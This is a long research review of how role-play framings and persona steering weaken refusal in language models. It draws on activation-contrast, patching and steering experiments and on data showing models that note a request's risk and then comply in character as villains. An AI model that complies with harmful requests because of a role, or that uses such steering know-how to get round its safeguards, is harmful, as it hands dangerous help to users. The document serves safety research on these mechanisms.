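In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured how role-play affects each signal in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public collections, and wrote a benign counterpart to each with the same topic and form. The models received every request on its own and inside each of four role-play framings that gave the model a professional role.

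Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With role-play, the average refusal rates across the four framings fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

To look for the internal change, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones. They calculated this harmful-benign contrast once over the tokens of the request and once over the assistant-start tokens. At each position, they then measured how much of the contrast found in plain requests was still there during role-play:

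score = (role-play contrast · plain contrast) / (plain contrast · plain contrast).

The dot means the same multiply-and-add step as in a projection. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it is left along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the two scores "harmfulness retention" and "refusal transfer". Readers could take these names to mean more than the scores measure, so "request score" and "assistant-start score" are safer.

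If each state had only two numbers, the plain contrast at the request might be (3, 1) and the role-play contrast (2.5, 0.5), which gives a request score of (7.5 + 0.5) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. At the assistant-start tokens, the plain contrast might be (2, 4) and the role-play contrast (1, 0), which gives a score of 2/20 = 0.1. Here the contrast shrinks from a length of about 4.5 to 1 and turns by about 63 degrees. The assistant-start contrast also shrank and turned in the real models. On AdvBench, its length fell to between 17% and 29% of the original where role-play had reversed a refusal.

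The researchers took the requests that each model had refused when asked on their own and split them by whether the model still refused them in role-play. The table gives average scores over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Collection | Model | Request score, refusal reversed | Assistant-start score, refusal reversed | Request score, refusal survived | Assistant-start score, refusal survived |
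|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | – | – |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
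| HarmBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.88 | 0.09 | – | – |

Role-play reversed all of Qwen3's refusals, so that model has none left to compare. On AdvBench, reversed refusals in the other three models had request scores of 0.75 to 0.80 but assistant-start scores of only 0.09 to 0.14. Refusals that survived had assistant-start scores of 0.26 to 0.30.

The request score is about as high for reversed refusals as for surviving ones, so it is a weak indicator of whether the model will refuse. The assistant-start score is a better indicator, since it was higher for surviving refusals than for reversed ones in all 20 combinations of model, collection and framing that had both kinds.

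But even surviving refusals kept less than half of the plain contrast on average, and there doesn't seem to be a fixed level below which refusal fails. On HarmBench, Llama's assistant-start score was higher for reversed refusals under one framing (0.41) than for surviving refusals under another (0.23), though only two refusals survived under the second.

Groups this small could distort the averages, so Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison with one shared reference contrast per model and collection, and left out framings with few surviving refusals. The gap between surviving and reversed refusals remained, ranging from 0.22 to 0.45.

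The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B under one framing. For requests where the model's response changed from refusal to harmful help, the average scores over all its layers were 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant-start tokens. Automatically generated role-play prompts produced a similar split in the three smaller models the researchers tried.

### Restoring the lost contrast

A weaker contrast might accompany the loss of refusal without causing it. To test this, the researchers restored what role-play had removed by adding the difference between the plain contrast and the role-play contrast to the hidden states at the assistant-start tokens. They did this at one layer and left the prompt unchanged.

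With the best settings, this restored every refusal that role-play had reversed in Llama, under all four framings and on both collections. In Gemma it restored between 76% and 100% of them, and in Qwen2.5 between 71% and 100%. Qwen3 was less consistent. Under some framings, its refusal rate rose by 99 or 100 percentage points, but under one it rose by 26.5 and under another by 0.2.

Changing the states just before the reply can therefore be enough to restore refusal. But the success rates are probably overstated, because the researchers tested each direction on the same requests they built it from and reported results for the best layer and strength.

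A simpler possibility is that the repair just pushes the model towards refusing, without undoing what the role-play did. Related edits in the same study also increased refusals of harmless requests, as a general push would. This explanation fits Joad and colleagues' finding that many different directions make a model refuse more of everything, and that some persona directions suppress refusal.

A further experiment on Llama uses activation patching, which avoids part of this problem. Chowdhury and colleagues recorded the outputs of three attention heads when part of the role-play framing was missing, then copied them into a run with that part present. The request was the same in both runs, and the model had produced the copied outputs itself. Across 258 requests, the rate of harmful replies fell by 56.2 percentage points. Patching randomly chosen groups of heads for comparison had no such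 effect.

This is better evidence that role-play changes refusal through states the model naturally produces, but the researchers didn't show that the heads act through the contrast their scores measure. They also tested whether one influential component works through a later group of heads, and found that holding those heads at their usual outputs left the component's effect unchanged. So they describe the fall in the assistant-start score as a pattern, "not an identified transfer mechanism".

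### Objections to the comparison

In the main comparison, plain requests came with a short, standard system message and role-play requests didn't. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the system message could therefore account for some of the difference between the two. Gemma's template has no slot for a system message, so it had none in either case, and its scores show the same pattern. This is some evidence that the system message doesn't explain the pattern, but it comes from only one model.

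Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it. Role-play instructions that come after the request therefore can't affect the hidden states of the request tokens, but they can affect those of the assistant-start tokens. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, this constraint explains some of the gap between the two scores.

Neither objection explains why surviving refusals have higher assistant-start scores than reversed ones, because both groups had the same role-play framing, had no system message, and were measured at the same position. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence than the difference between the two scores.

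However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of playing a character, because the framings also included other elements. A professional role is also closer to the Assistant than a ship's captain is, so the results might be different with the captain.

A difference in hidden states between harmful and benign requests doesn't prove that the model understands harm. If one request mentions poison and its benign counterpart mentions medicine, the difference may partly reflect vocabulary. Nobody independently checked the benign counterparts, and two of those for AdvBench turned out to be faulty. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that such a signal affects judgements about harm, because they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, but their experiment didn't involve role-play.

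A model may still have information about harm when its average states for harmful and harmless requests are close together, because individual states can carry enough information to tell the requests apart. The written reasoning of some models suggests that they retain this information after the assistant-start tokens.

### Noting the risk and complying anyway

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, examined the reasoning models write before they reply in character. They took 80 characters from the four moral levels used by Yi and colleagues, from paragons to villains, and paired each with five harmful requests rewritten to fit the character. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning identified the request as harmful and whether it argued that the character had to comply. A judge also labelled the final replies.

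The table covers the 20 villains and the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read.

| Model | Notes the risk | Argues that the role requires compliance | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% |

Each percentage is a share of all villain cases, including those in which the model refused. The table therefore doesn't show how often a model noted the risk and then complied, but we can calculate a minimum. Qwen3-32B noted the risk in 66.0% of cases and complied in 86.0%. These add up to 152%, so it must have done both in at least 52% of cases. The same calculation gives at least 47% for DeepSeek and 28% for Qwen3-8B.

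Even if Qwen3-32B complied every time it noted the risk, Qin and colleagues' table implies that it noted the risk in at most 77% of the cases where it complied. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the reasoning identified the harm and then justified compliance.

GPT-OSS noted the risk most often and complied least. It also scored very low on staying in character, and the researchers think it often left the role before it could produce a justification. Noticing the danger evidently isn't enough to make a model break character, since the other three models usually reasoned that the character would comply. A model playing a ruthless captain, for example, might note that a remedy is dangerous and then reason that the captain would recommend it anyway.

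Qwen3-32B's compliance with harmful requests depended heavily on the kind of character it played. It complied with 57.9% of the requests without a character, 16.0% as a paragon, 27.0% as a flawed but good character, 83.7% as an egoist and 86.0% as a villain. The difference wasn't due to the villains getting easier requests, because in a separate check without a character, the model complied with 60.0% of the paragons' requests and 60.0% of the villains'.

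Role-play can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't compare good and bad characters, so it isn't known whether the harmful-benign contrast at the assistant-start tokens stays stronger when a model plays a highly moral character. If the contrast matters as they suggest, it should stay stronger for such a character.

Both studies found that a model can comply while still holding information about harm. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the assistant-start score for Qwen3 14B in reasoning mode before the reasoning began, and it was only 0.07 on AdvBench for reversed refusals. The Qwen3 models that Qin and colleagues tested often wrote about the risk after that point. If the 14B model behaves similarly, it still holds information about harm even where the average contrast is weak.

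Qin and colleagues treat reasoning only as a proxy for a model's internal states, which it doesn't record directly. When they hid the final replies, another judge could predict from the reasoning whether the model would comply, with 93.5% agreement. Even so, the model may have been justifying a choice that was largely settled in its hidden states before the reasoning began.

The three models that usually complied also failed to mention any risk in 34% to 46% of villain cases. In those cases, they may have missed the danger or detected it without mentioning it. Measuring the harm signal at the end of each request, as Zhao and colleagues did, could help distinguish these possibilities.

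## Whether refusing and returning to the Assistant are one mechanism

When a model playing the captain stops to explain that it is a language model and can't recommend the remedy, it both refuses and goes back to speaking as the Assistant. Training may have built one mechanism that does both, since developers mostly teach refusal through dialogues in which the Assistant refuses.

The argument for a single reset has four premises:

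1. The model recognises a disallowed request while it is in character.
2. Recognising the request makes the model refuse.
3. Refusing brings back the Assistant.
4. One component inside the model does all of this.

The first premise has fairly good support, since much of the difference between the hidden states for harmful and benign requests remains during role-play. The second is only sometimes true, because models often note a risk and comply anyway. A reset could still explain the refusals that do occur, so the argument depends mostly on the last two premises.

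### Does refusing bring back the Assistant?

Models' behaviour is enough to show that refusing and returning to the Assistant don't always occur together. A model playing a captain can refuse in the captain's voice, and a model can admit to being an AI without refusing anything. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B complied with fewer harmful requests when it played a paragon than when it had no character. It evidently didn't need to start out as the Assistant in order to refuse, although compliance rates can't show whether it sometimes dropped the paragon to do so.

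Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity of −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 97 degrees) and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B (about 93 degrees). If refusing normally moved the hidden state towards the Assistant, and the cases above were exceptions, the refusal direction should point partly along the axis.

Adding a vector along the refusal direction changes the score on the axis by the vector's length times this cosine. A vector of length 10 therefore lowers Llama's score by 1.18 and Qwen's by 0.6, which moves both models slightly away from the Assistant.

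The result doesn't depend much on the layer. In Llama, the cosine stayed between −0.05 and −0.14 at every layer that Zhong and Li list from the fifth onwards. In Qwen, it changed sign several times but stayed within 0.09 of zero. Their axis also seems to measure something real, because it had a cosine of about 0.52 with the main direction along which 88 character traits varied.

Zhong and Li took the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt and the axis from the model's responses, which could make the two directions look less alike than they are. Comparing them at the same tokens would be fairer, ideally while the model is playing a character.

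Steering is another way to check whether refusing brings back the Assistant. Joad and colleagues steered three models with directions for 11 kinds of refusal, then had a judge model sort the resulting refusals by the reason given. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with the direction for requests that assume the model has a human life, all the refusals cited the model's nature or abilities. Asked about stealing money, for example, a steered model replied that it was an AI assistant without feelings, combining a refusal with the Assistant's usual statement about itself.

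Other directions produced refusals in which the model didn't say it was an AI. Most of the safety directions led Gemma to talk about harm, law or ethics, and one sample refusal included the words "I am a writer". In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, even the direction for human-life requests most often produced refusals on safety grounds (48% and 64%). Pushing a model towards refusing therefore doesn't reliably make it say that it is an AI. None of the models was playing a character, so the experiment couldn't show a return to the Assistant.

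### A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

In their main experiment, Zhong and Li studied the reverse effect, that of persona on refusal. They built a persona vector for being "compliant", added it to the hidden states at one late layer, and gave the models 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal by removing the same direction at various layers.

The table shows the percentage of replies in each category. "Neither" means the reply contained no recognised refusal phrase and the safety judges didn't flag it as harmful.

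| Intervention | Llama refuses | Llama harmful | Llama neither | Qwen refuses | Qwen harmful | Qwen neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Add the compliant direction | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| Add it, remove it two layers earlier | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Add it, remove it at the same layer | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
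| Add it, remove it two layers later | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| Add it, remove it four layers later | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| Add it, remove a random direction two layers later | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

The most impressive restoration, to 96.8% in Llama, is the least informative, because removing a direction at the layer where it was just added largely undoes the intervention. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1) and the compliant direction runs along the first number. Adding 3 gives (5, 1), and removing the direction then gives (0, 1). Removing the direction from the original state would also give (0, 1). The 96.8% is therefore the refusal rate of an unsteered Llama with its natural component along this direction removed at that layer, so Llama hardly needs that component to refuse.

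Removing the direction two layers before adding it did almost nothing. The same should happen wherever the direction is added, because the removal comes before the push. The failure therefore doesn't show that the effect belongs to a narrow band of late layers, though Zhong and Li treat it as evidence of this.

Removing the added direction two layers later is a better test, because the layers in between could have passed on its effect in a form that removal wouldn't catch. Llama's refusal rate still returned to 85.9%, so most of the suppression still depended on the direction itself. Removal four layers after the addition restored the rate to only 49.8%. Zhong and Li also tried removing a random direction, but only at the position two layers after the addition. This left the refusal rate at 1.6%, so the recovery there wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the hidden state.

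They also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction. Adding it at an earlier layer than the compliant direction left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at one later layer raised the rate to 42.8% and at two later layers to 65.5%. They concluded that the compliant persona stops the model from expressing a refusal, not from working out that it should refuse.

The failure of the early addition is hard to interpret, though. One safety classifier flagged 98.1% of those replies as unsafe, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them, with an average score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.05 for the unsteered model. The replies may have been broken text. The later additions worked better, but many refusal directions make a model refuse more requests of every kind, so their success doesn't show that they repaired what the persona had changed.

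Zhong and Li call the "neither" replies "degenerate", and over half of Llama's steered replies were in this category. This leftover category probably contains more than gibberish, since 25.9% of Qwen's replies fell into it without any steering, and both steered models stayed coherent on all 50 harmless questions in a separate check. It could also include refusals that use none of the listed phrases, such as the captain's "We turn for port". Still, fewer than half of Llama's steered replies were what one would expect from a persona that helps with anything.

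To build the "compliant" direction, Zhong and Li compared hidden states under instructions to answer fully with those under instructions to withhold, deflect or refuse. The direction therefore runs partly from refusing to not refusing, which makes it less surprising that adding it reduces refusals.

The compliant direction's cosine with the refusal direction was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that these values are too far from −1 for the compliant direction to work only by cancelling refusal. But a push of length 10 along the compliant direction would lower Llama's projection on the refusal direction by 1.8 and Qwen's by 2.8. How much this matters depends on how large the projection was before the push, so partial cancellation remains possible.

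The compliant direction had a positive cosine with the Assistant Axis, 0.100 in Llama and 0.127 in Qwen. The push that nearly eliminated Llama's refusals therefore also moved the model slightly towards the Assistant, at least at the layer where Zhong and Li applied it. If a single reset produced both refusal and the return to the Assistant, we would expect that push to move the model away from the Assistant.

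The experiment doesn't show what would happen to the captain, because the system message told the models that they were helpful assistants, nobody asked them to play a character, and the judges didn't record who was speaking. The title, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, is stronger than this evidence supports. In the abstract listed by the conference, Zhong and Li say more cautiously that personas can condition refusal and that the two kinds of representation interact.

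### Does bringing back the Assistant produce refusal?

Perhaps the order is reversed, and the model first returns to the Assistant persona, then refuses as the Assistant normally would. If so, pushing a model towards the Assistant should make it refuse more.

Lu and colleagues tested this with persona-based jailbreaks, which instruct a model to play someone likely to go along with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. Their three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases with the persona, and in 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

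Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly kept answering but changed what they recommended. For example, an unsteered Llama playing a violent environmental extremist suggested vandalism and attacks on a company's supply chain. When steered towards the Assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

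If a captain did the same, he might answer the question about the sick sailor by advising rest, water and a visit to a doctor. The user would get no dangerous advice, and the model would never say it couldn't help. Depending on how much of the captain's voice remained, this could be a fade into the Assistant's manner or just a kinder captain. Lu and colleagues recorded whether the answers were harmful, but not whether the character was still speaking, so we can't tell from their result which of these happened.

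Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful. Most of them already worked, so there wasn't much room for a large increase.

The experiment therefore supports a link between the Assistant and harmlessness, but provides little evidence that the Assistant is linked to refusal. A reset to the Assistant could make answers safer without making the model refuse, so something else would have to explain why models so often refuse when they drop a role.

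### Distance from the Assistant and later harm

Lu and colleagues also looked for the link without steering. They combined 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to get 2,750 opening exchanges, and measured how far each first answer was from the Assistant. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, for a total of 1.21 million combinations per model.

Openings farther from the Assistant led to harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these shows that a straight-line relationship with distance can account for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Most of the variation must come from something else, and the contrast between the angel and the demon suggests that the role itself matters.

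Openings near the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far away could lead to harmful or harmless ones. Lu and colleagues think that leaving the Assistant persona allows harmful traits but doesn't guarantee them. This fits the captain example too, since a kind captain and a ruthless one could both be far from the Assistant, but only the ruthless one would recommend the remedy.

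These scores describe where the model was before the harmful question arrived. If a reset returned the model to the Assistant equally well from any position, its earlier distance should matter little. The correlation counts against that kind of reset, but it is compatible with one that weakens as the model gets farther from the Assistant. To find out whether such a reset occurs, researchers would need to measure the model's position on the axis again as it read the harmful question, and compare the conversations in which it refused with those in which it complied.

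### A feature for the Assistant that reduces misalignment

The closest thing to a single component comes from research on emergent misalignment. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported which features weaken when training on bad advice makes a model malicious. It used a sparse autoencoder with two million features to compare activity in a middle layer of GPT-4o before and after the training, then examined the 1,000 features that had weakened most.

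Amplifying some of these features made the malicious models behave well again. Several of the ten most effective features related to giving advice or answering questions, which fits a helpful assistant, but others related to less obvious things, such as sad news and quotations in official announcements.

The feature that had weakened most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Amplifying it brought misalignment below 1% in every malicious model, while incoherence stayed below 1%. In conversations, the feature was most active on the last of the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. Amplifying it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while subtracting it made them abstract and whimsical.

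A component shared by refusal and the return to the Assistant might look roughly like this feature, which is tied to the Assistant, affects whether the model behaves badly, and is most active at the assistant-start tokens. During role-play, the contrast between harmful and benign requests also weakened most at those tokens. No one has shown that the two observations are connected, but it would be worth checking whether the feature weakens when a model takes on the role of the captain.

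However, the feature doesn't seem to work like a simple switch. Many of the features that restored good behaviour did little to make the original model malicious when OpenAI subtracted them, while features for malicious personas worked in both directions. OpenAI therefore describes the malicious features as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. A model can presumably lose some of its protection and still behave well if nothing drives it towards harm, which would help explain the angel.

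This is limited evidence about role-play, for two reasons. First, OpenAI changed the models' weights by fine-tuning, while the captain exists only because of an instruction. The same model can return to the Assistant a moment later. Second, OpenAI scored misalignment and incoherence, not refusal, so a malicious model that started giving sensible advice would count as a success even if it never refused anything.

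OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any other persona suppresses the default one. Instructing a model to role-play may suppress it less, since a feature that represents being an AI usually stayed active when Gemma played a janitor.

### Separate directions can belong to one circuit

The evidence so far suggests that refusal and the Assistant persona are quite separate. But the near-right angle between their directions is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because two directions at right angles can still depend on each other if a later layer uses one to compute the other.

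The refusal and Assistant directions can have a cosine of zero even if movement along one causes movement along the other. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the Assistant direction is (0, 1), and a later layer adds the state's refusal component to its Assistant component. A state of (2, 0) then becomes (2, 2), so refusing has brought back the Assistant. If researchers remove the refusal component before that layer, the state becomes (0, 0) and stays there.

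In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a second refusal direction at right angles to the usual one. When they removed either direction while a model read 128 harmful requests, the other appeared more weakly in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions u and w count as independent if removing w leaves the hidden state's cosine with u unchanged at every layer,

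cos(h, u) = cos(h without w, u),

and if the same is true with u and w exchanged. In the toy example, the refusal and Assistant directions fail this test, because removing refusal changes the state's later position along the Assistant direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues applied the test only to pairs of refusal directions, so it hasn't yet settled anything about role-play. But they found several refusal directions that influenced whether a model refused while barely affecting one another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together weakened refusal further, which suggests that they don't all represent the same thing. If refusal alone involves several mechanisms, a single component that handles both refusal and the return to the Assistant is less likely.

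There is better evidence that different kinds of refusal share a part. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that nobody could answer, such as ones about things that don't exist. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests: one harmful, one unanswerable, and an acceptable version of each. They found a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the hidden state for the acceptable version from the hidden state for its harmful or unanswerable counterpart.

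In six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The two kinds differed most in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it afterward.

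This could extend to the captain. The model might first commit to refusing the sick sailor's remedy, and later layers might then determine whether the captain or the Assistant delivers the refusal. That would explain how the same model can refuse in either voice. But refusing wouldn't itself bring back the Assistant, because the speaker would be chosen in a later step. Son and colleagues didn't test characters, so this is only a possibility.

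Refusals that involve being an AI seem to share less with safety refusals. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues found that the direction for requests that assume a human life had a cosine of 0.234 with the direction for their main safety set, but 0.586 with that for a second safety set. After they removed a safety direction, Gemma still refused 45% of the human-life requests, but at most 15% of any safety set. It had refused all of these requests beforehand. The other two models refused 40% and 47% of the human-life requests after the removal, but Joad and colleagues had chosen the requests based on Gemma's behaviour, so those models may not have refused all of them to begin with.

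The same refusals look more alike when compared by their sparse autoencoder features. Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal at one layer of Gemma, and the lists for human-life requests and the main safety set shared 932. This overlap may be too high, because both lists came from comparisons with the same pool of harmless requests. Joad and colleagues also report about 893 features common to all 11 sets at that layer but only 767 shared by some pairs of sets, which is impossible if both counts use the same lists. A shared core is still plausible, since steering with any of the directions made the models refuse more.

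Shared features aren't enough to show that one mechanism produces both refusal and the return to the Assistant. Researchers would have to show that those features affect both whether the model refuses and which persona speaks.

In the most detailed search for such components during role-play, Chowdhury and colleagues found several in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied two parts of a role-play framing. One acted most strongly through a group of three attention heads, and the other through a feed-forward module, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For the second part, replacing that module's output with its output from a run without the framing reduced harmful replies by 40.6 percentage points. Doing the same with a later group of heads reduced them by 34.4 points, and doing both reduced them by 53.1 points.

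Together, the two components have a larger effect than either has alone, but a smaller one than the sum of their separate effects, so they probably overlap in what they do. Chowdhury and colleagues call this combined influence, not a pathway, and don't claim to have identified a unique circuit. They measured refusal and harmful help but didn't record whether the Assistant had returned.

A direct test would start with conversations in which a model playing the captain drops the role unprompted and refuses. Researchers would remove the refusal direction just before the reply, then check whether the captain or the Assistant replied and how the score on the Assistant Axis changed in later layers. If refusing brings back the Assistant, the model should carry on as the captain. If the model instead explains that it is an AI but still answers the question, the Assistant can return without a refusal.

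The reverse test would hold the model's score on the Assistant Axis at the captain's usual value and leave the refusal direction alone. If the captain then refused in his own voice, that would show that the model can refuse without returning to the Assistant. Researchers would need to repeat both tests with several refusal directions, because a model with only one removed could still refuse through another.

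## When in a conversation the return happens

A model that has played the captain for twenty turns may give its twenty-first reply as the Assistant. The return to the Assistant may have happened before that reply began, midway through the captain's recommendation of the remedy, or gradually over earlier turns without anyone noticing. Researchers would have to look for the cause at different tokens in each case.

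### Before the reply begins

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model answering without reasoning first has to decide at the boundary between the user's message and its answer whether to refuse. This fits the finding that changing hidden states at the assistant-start tokens can restore refusals during role-play. But features that bring back the Assistant take effect while the model is still reading a user's message, so the choice of speaker may begin slightly earlier.

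Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used a second model to translate Gemma-3-27B's hidden states into plain language in the lead-up to a refusal. A judge without access to the request labelled each translation as neutral, a safety concern or a refusal. When a medical request was unsafe, a safety concern appeared while Gemma was still processing the request, before the decision whether to refuse. Some of the content in the translations may come from the second model rather than from Gemma, and Gemma wasn't role-playing, but the order agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found by other methods.

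If the latest message largely determines who speaks next, it should also predict where the reply falls on the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues tested this on 15,000 user messages from conversations of up to 15 turns, in which other language models played the users. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fitted a linear formula that predicted the score of the next reply. They fitted another formula to predict how far that score had moved since the previous reply. The usual measure of success is

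R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

R² is 0 for a formula that does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 for a perfect one. It was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position of the next reply, but only 0.10 for the change from the previous reply.

These numbers are consistent with each other. Suppose a question about charts always puts the captain at a score of 2, and a request for a ghost story always puts him at −2. The latest message then predicts his position perfectly. It predicts the change in his position much less well, because a chart question moves him by 4 after a ghost story and by 0 after another chart question. If the two kinds of message came in random order, R² would be 1 for the position and 0.5 for the change.

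By the same reasoning, if only the latest message mattered and successive messages were unrelated, the real R² for the change should be about 0.27 to 0.39. The much lower figure probably means users tend to stay on a subject. When one message about grief follows another, for example, the score hardly changes.

As Lu and colleagues point out, earlier turns can therefore matter a great deal by shaping what the user writes next. In one of their examples, a user complains that the model is still hedging, which makes sense only if it hedged before. The formula also leaves 23% to 47% of the variation in position unexplained, and earlier turns could account for some of that. Part of the formula's success may come from distinguishing coding sessions from personal conversations. A better test would send the same message after many different histories and measure how much the replies' scores varied.

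Lu and colleagues also grouped messages by meaning to see which kinds preceded high and low scores. Models stayed near the Assistant persona when users asked for bounded tasks such as a checklist, technical explanations, edits to a draft or practical instructions. They moved away when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what they experienced, wanted writing in a particular voice or confided something painful. Coding and writing conversations stayed close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI drifted away in all three models.

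The captain might therefore move closer to the Assistant when a user asks how to splice a rope than when the user argues with him at length about machine consciousness. The question "Are you an AI?" is different because it has a short factual answer that the Assistant routinely gives. Applying the result to a captain is a guess, since the models in this experiment had no assigned character and began as the Assistant.

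Reasoning models have more time to drop a character before the user sees anything. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four of them write five separate chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five replies from each chain. Replies that followed the same chain agreed with each other more than replies to the same prompt in general, so the prompt alone had not settled whether the model would refuse.

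The researchers then examined more closely the prompts where the choice of reasoning chain most affected the outcome. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of reasoning often determined the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. A reasoning model could stop playing the captain at any point in its reasoning and then begin its reply as the Assistant.

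If a model without reasoning returns to the Assistant persona before it starts its reply, the change should be visible at the assistant-start tokens. The score on the Assistant Axis would be high there, even though it was low throughout the captain's last reply. Copying the model's internal states at those tokens into a run where it stays in character as the captain should make it reply as the Assistant from the first word.

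Random sampling limits how much these hidden states can explain. Two runs with the same text have the same hidden states up to the start of the reply, apart from tiny rounding differences. If one run continues as the captain and the other as the Assistant, the states determined only the odds, and the random choice of tokens must have decided the outcome.

### Partway through a reply

A model can also begin a dangerous answer and then refuse to finish it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user had disguised a harmful request, and the model wrote one sentence of an answer before saying that it couldn't give details.

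Two things delayed the refusal. The model had the pieces of the request but didn't combine them until its own answer had spelled out what the user wanted. By then it was mid-sentence, and it was more likely to finish the sentence than to break off. When the sentence ended, features for harmful requests combined with features for starting a new sentence, and the model refused. Artificially activating a feature for the complete request at an earlier point could make the model refuse immediately.

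The researchers couldn't fully explain why Haiku hadn't started refusing sooner, because their method doesn't show what determines which tokens a model's attention heads read from. Haiku also wasn't playing a character, so its late refusal wasn't a return to the Assistant. When a user openly asks the captain about a dangerous remedy, the model has nothing to decode, but it might still finish the captain's sentence before returning to the Assistant persona.

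*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which may be why late refusals are uncommon. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the base model, which had no safety training. When they supplied the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

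A model can thus avoid a harmful answer by learning very little. The probability of the whole answer is a product,

p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(rest | request, first token).

Training can bring this close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never starts the answer, but training has not made it any more likely to stop once it has started.

To check whether this happens in practice, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

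D = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)],

where P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to the next token w. The divergence is zero when the models agree. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give about 1.76, while (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) give only 0.02. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

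Qi and colleagues suggest that the training examples are responsible. People who write example answers for training don't naturally begin an answer with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

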